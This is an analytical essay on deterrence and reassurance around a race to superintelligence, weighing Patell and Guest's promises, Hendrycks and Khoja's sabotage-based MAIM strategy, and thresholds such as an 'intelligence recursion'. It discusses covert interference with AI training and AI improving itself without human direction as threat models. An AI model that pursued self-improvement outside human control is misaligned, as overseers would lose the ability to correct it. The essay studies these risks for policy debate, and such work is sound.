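The game assumes that A will get a decisive advantage if B waits. A real rival would be unsure whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States is on course to get it, and whether Americans would use it to destroy other states' independence. Suppose the rival puts the first chance at 20 per cent, the second at 50 per cent if the first holds, and the third at 30 per cent if both do. The overall chance is 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.30, or 3 per cent, and the rival waits. If it were certain of the first two, the overall chance would be 30 per cent and it would attack, unless American reassurance could lower that estimate to 10 per cent.

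This is why Patell and Guest are more hopeful about realistic cases than about the hardest one. The United States may only need to make a doubtful rival somewhat less worried. The promise also may not have to last forever if the rival expects to catch up within a few years.

Doubt about a capability therefore protects the state developing it, at least for a while. But if the rival's spies reported a breakthrough, the rival's first two estimates might jump to 80 and 90 per cent, and the overall chance to nearly 22 per cent. The United States would then have to get the third estimate below 14 per cent, possibly within weeks, so measures that take years to become believable have to be in place before the breakthrough.

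Reassurance is much more likely to prevent a war than to prevent sabotage, because B's decision depends as much on what it would lose by attacking, *c*, as on how likely it thinks the danger is, *p*. If B expected nuclear retaliation, *c* might be 150, and B would wait unless *p* was above 75 per cent. If hackers could cripple the project and *c* was only 4, the limit would fall to 2 per cent. The rival that put the danger at 3 per cent would then send in the hackers, even though it would not have started a war. In the game, attacks always work. If hacking had only an even chance of success, its limit would rise to 4 per cent and the same rival would wait.

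### What the United States could do now

Patell and Guest don't think any single measure available today would be enough to reassure rivals, but they think several together might be. They start with diplomacy. Private assurances prove little because a government can give them without meaning them, but regular meetings let each side notice when the other's aims change, and let Washington learn whether anyone believes its promises.

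AI developers could also write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that define how a model should behave. A government with access to the model could later remove this provision, but it would still be a signal to rivals. The signal would be stronger if removing the provision required a public process and an audit.

Other measures concern the people and institutions that would decide whether to use force. A president could appoint officials who have been cautious about using it. The Pentagon could stop granting AI-derived weapons "waived" status, which lets it tell only a handful of members of Congress about a secret programme. It could also state that it would use such weapons only in response to aggression. Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike, and close the exceptions that let presidents delay reporting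 covert operations. Congress would need to word these rules carefully. A 2014 war powers bill covered combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but a strike with AI-derived weapons might involve no troops and end within hours.

These steps might add a little to the penalty for breaking a promise, though far less than the 100 in the example. They would do more to give a rival reason to lower its estimate of *p*, since the rival could see that more people would have to agree before the United States attacked. They could also backfire. If Washington announced special rules for weapons invented by AI, or rewrote its directive on autonomous weapons to cover them, a rival might conclude that the United States was about to have such weapons.

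Patell and Guest's more speculative ideas are meant to create the large penalty. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. It could build weapons that physically cannot fire until someone attacks. Or it could install a system that shut down its own military data centres if it struck first. A machine would then limit what a president could do, much as automated nuclear launch would, and an enemy could disarm the country by forging the signal that it had struck first. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would agree to anything like this today, and are far from sure that it should.

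### Threatening sabotage instead

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that promises would reassure rivals. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja of the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, argues that Russia, for example, would take no comfort from an American assurance of peaceful intentions. The 2025 strategy relies instead on mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which a country that tries to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to disable the project.

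The rivals would start by spying, then secretly interfere with the AI's training. Next they would openly launch cyberattacks and then missile strikes on data centres or their power plants, and finally turn to wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues think that this threat already exists, since large data centres are hard to hide and expensive to bury. They deny calling for attacks. They want governments to make the situation safer by building data centres far from cities, agreeing not to fortify them, and letting inspectors distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary ones.

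The strategy gives a mixed answer on whether the thresholds should be clear. Under the strategy, states should "clarify the escalation ladder", so that each knows what the others are ready to do and doesn't mistake a cyberattack for the start of a war. The strategy is much vaguer about what would trigger escalation. A state can expect sabotage if "any" rival thinks its project poses an unacceptable risk, and each rival makes that judgement for itself.

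Hendrycks and Khoja are more specific and name one threshold, an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design the next generation of AI with no human involvement. They also defend some vagueness, noting that American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack and that nobody has tested where the line is. But they reject a threshold such as "artificial general intelligence" as too empty to shape a rival's expectations. They would begin with somewhat ambiguous lines and clarify them through continuing talks.

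### What a vague threshold would do

The nuclear comparison makes vague thresholds look more effective than they would be for AI. In the island example, a 5 per cent chance of punishment was enough to deter, because the punishment was twenty times the size of the prize. A country whose AI project is sabotaged mostly loses just the project. Critics at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, object that it would lose about as much by stopping voluntarily. Suppose a successful project would be worth 100 and costs 20 to build. A country that cares only about the average result goes ahead unless it puts the chance of sabotage above 80 per cent, so a vague threat that it rates at 30 per cent won't stop it.

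Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can be useful even if it doesn't stop the project, because it can push a country towards safer methods and more spending on protection. This is plausible. If a reckless method would bring a benefit of 100 but has a 50 per cent chance of provoking sabotage that wipes it out, and a careful one would bring 80 with a 10 per cent chance, the careful method is worth 72 on average and the reckless one 50. But the country has to know which methods its rivals object to, so the best argument for the threat is also an argument for clear thresholds.

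A vague threshold would also put harmless projects at risk. If three rivals each have a 10 per cent chance of finding an ordinary project intolerable, the chance that at least one of them attacks it is 27 per cent. Lonergan treats the promise that those who comply will be safe as part of deterrence. That promise would then be hard to believe, and a country would have less reason to be careful.

Even an intelligence recursion is hard to define. If AI systems did almost all of a laboratory's research but a person approved each training run, rivals could argue about whether the process was fully autonomous, just as diplomats argue about human control of weapons. Rivals would also struggle to detect a recursion from outside. In *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI, calls the red lines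 unclear and impossible to monitor. He also warns that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most forecasts it would take months or years.

Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, adds that a victim may not know who was responsible. Hendrycks and Khoja say this doesn't matter, since sabotage stops a project whoever did it. But it does matter for their other purpose, which is to use early attacks to warn a country that it has gone too far. The original strategy recommends interference that could pass for an ordinary fault in training, and a laboratory that thinks it has a software bug will fix the bug and carry on.

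Lonergan doubts that states can deter the development of superintelligence at all. Nobody can describe it precisely or name a reliable sign that a rival is about to reach it, and progress may not come in a single step that everyone recognises. If states expect superintelligence to give them an enormous advantage, no threat may be large enough to stop them from pursuing it. She thinks states have a better chance of deterring particular uses of military AI, though she allows that threats to data centres, energy supplies and access to chips might influence a rival's plans.

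Patell and Guest's proposal largely avoids this criticism because it is about how the United States would use its AI, whatever the AI turns out to be. But it depends on rivals believing the promise, whereas they can prepare to sabotage a project without trusting anyone. Inspections would help both approaches because they could show rivals that a project was harmless, giving them less reason to attack it.

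### Does a race defeat its own purpose?

Those who want the United States to race to superintelligence usually argue that the first country to have it will gain a decisive military advantage, and that its rivals know this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions but argue that, if true, they make racing a mistake because they give rivals good reason to attack an American project before it succeeds.

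The United States could avoid this danger if its rivals did not understand the stakes, but then they would not be racing and the United States would have no need to hurry. It could try to keep the project secret, but one that size would be hard to hide. Its rivals might also hold off attacking because they thought they could win, but then the race would be too close to leave time for safety. Spying creates a similar dilemma, since rivals will keep up if they can steal the technology and may attack if they can't. Katzke and Futerman add that even a successful project could end American democracy by putting too much power in a few people's hands.

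They describe the choice as a trust dilemma, much like the earlier arms-race game. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. On these figures, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. But if racing alone were worth 12 instead of 2, each country would do better to race whatever the other did. A president who expected to control superintelligence, and did not expect an attack, might well value racing alone at 12.

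The argument won't persuade someone who thinks the dangers are small. It is strongest against people who say that superintelligence would decide everything but still expect rivals to stand by while the United States builds it. Rendall and colleagues add that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, so an all-out American effort might provoke the competition it was meant to win.

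### What governments had done by December 2026

No government seems to have promised not to use a decisive AI advantage to endanger other states' survival. The United States has promised in general terms to respect other countries' sovereignty, in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué with China. Patell and Guest suggest building on those pledges.

American statements about AI have mostly emphasized dominance rather than restraint. The National Security Strategy says that AI "will decide the future of military power", according to CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*. Quaranto, who writes on peace policy at the University of Notre Dame, quotes Hegseth's January strategy as promising to "accelerate America's military AI dominance". In September 2026 President Trump said that whoever wins AI wins. Such language may help raise money and recruit engineers, but a worried rival could take it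 as evidence that a decisive advantage is possible and that Washington wants one.

The 2026 National Defense Strategy was more reassuring. It said that "a decent peace" was possible on terms favourable to Americans that China could also accept. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank that considers China bent on changing the international order, complained that this claim had no substance. The claim also does not mention AI, so Beijing can learn little from it about what Washington would do with superintelligence.

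On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In his speech, which the Prime Minister's Office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he warned that AI might soon be improving itself without human direction. He wants to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" that would include disclosure of risks and independent checks.

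Burnham's proposal addresses the danger that everyone loses control of AI, not the danger that one country keeps control and uses AI to dominate the rest. A rival might find a superintelligence that faithfully obeyed the American president more frightening than one that obeyed nobody. The compact could still help indirectly. If governments agreed that AI must not improve itself without human direction, they would have a shared version of the threshold that Hendrycks and Khoja want, and they could use independent checks to find out whether anyone had crossed it.
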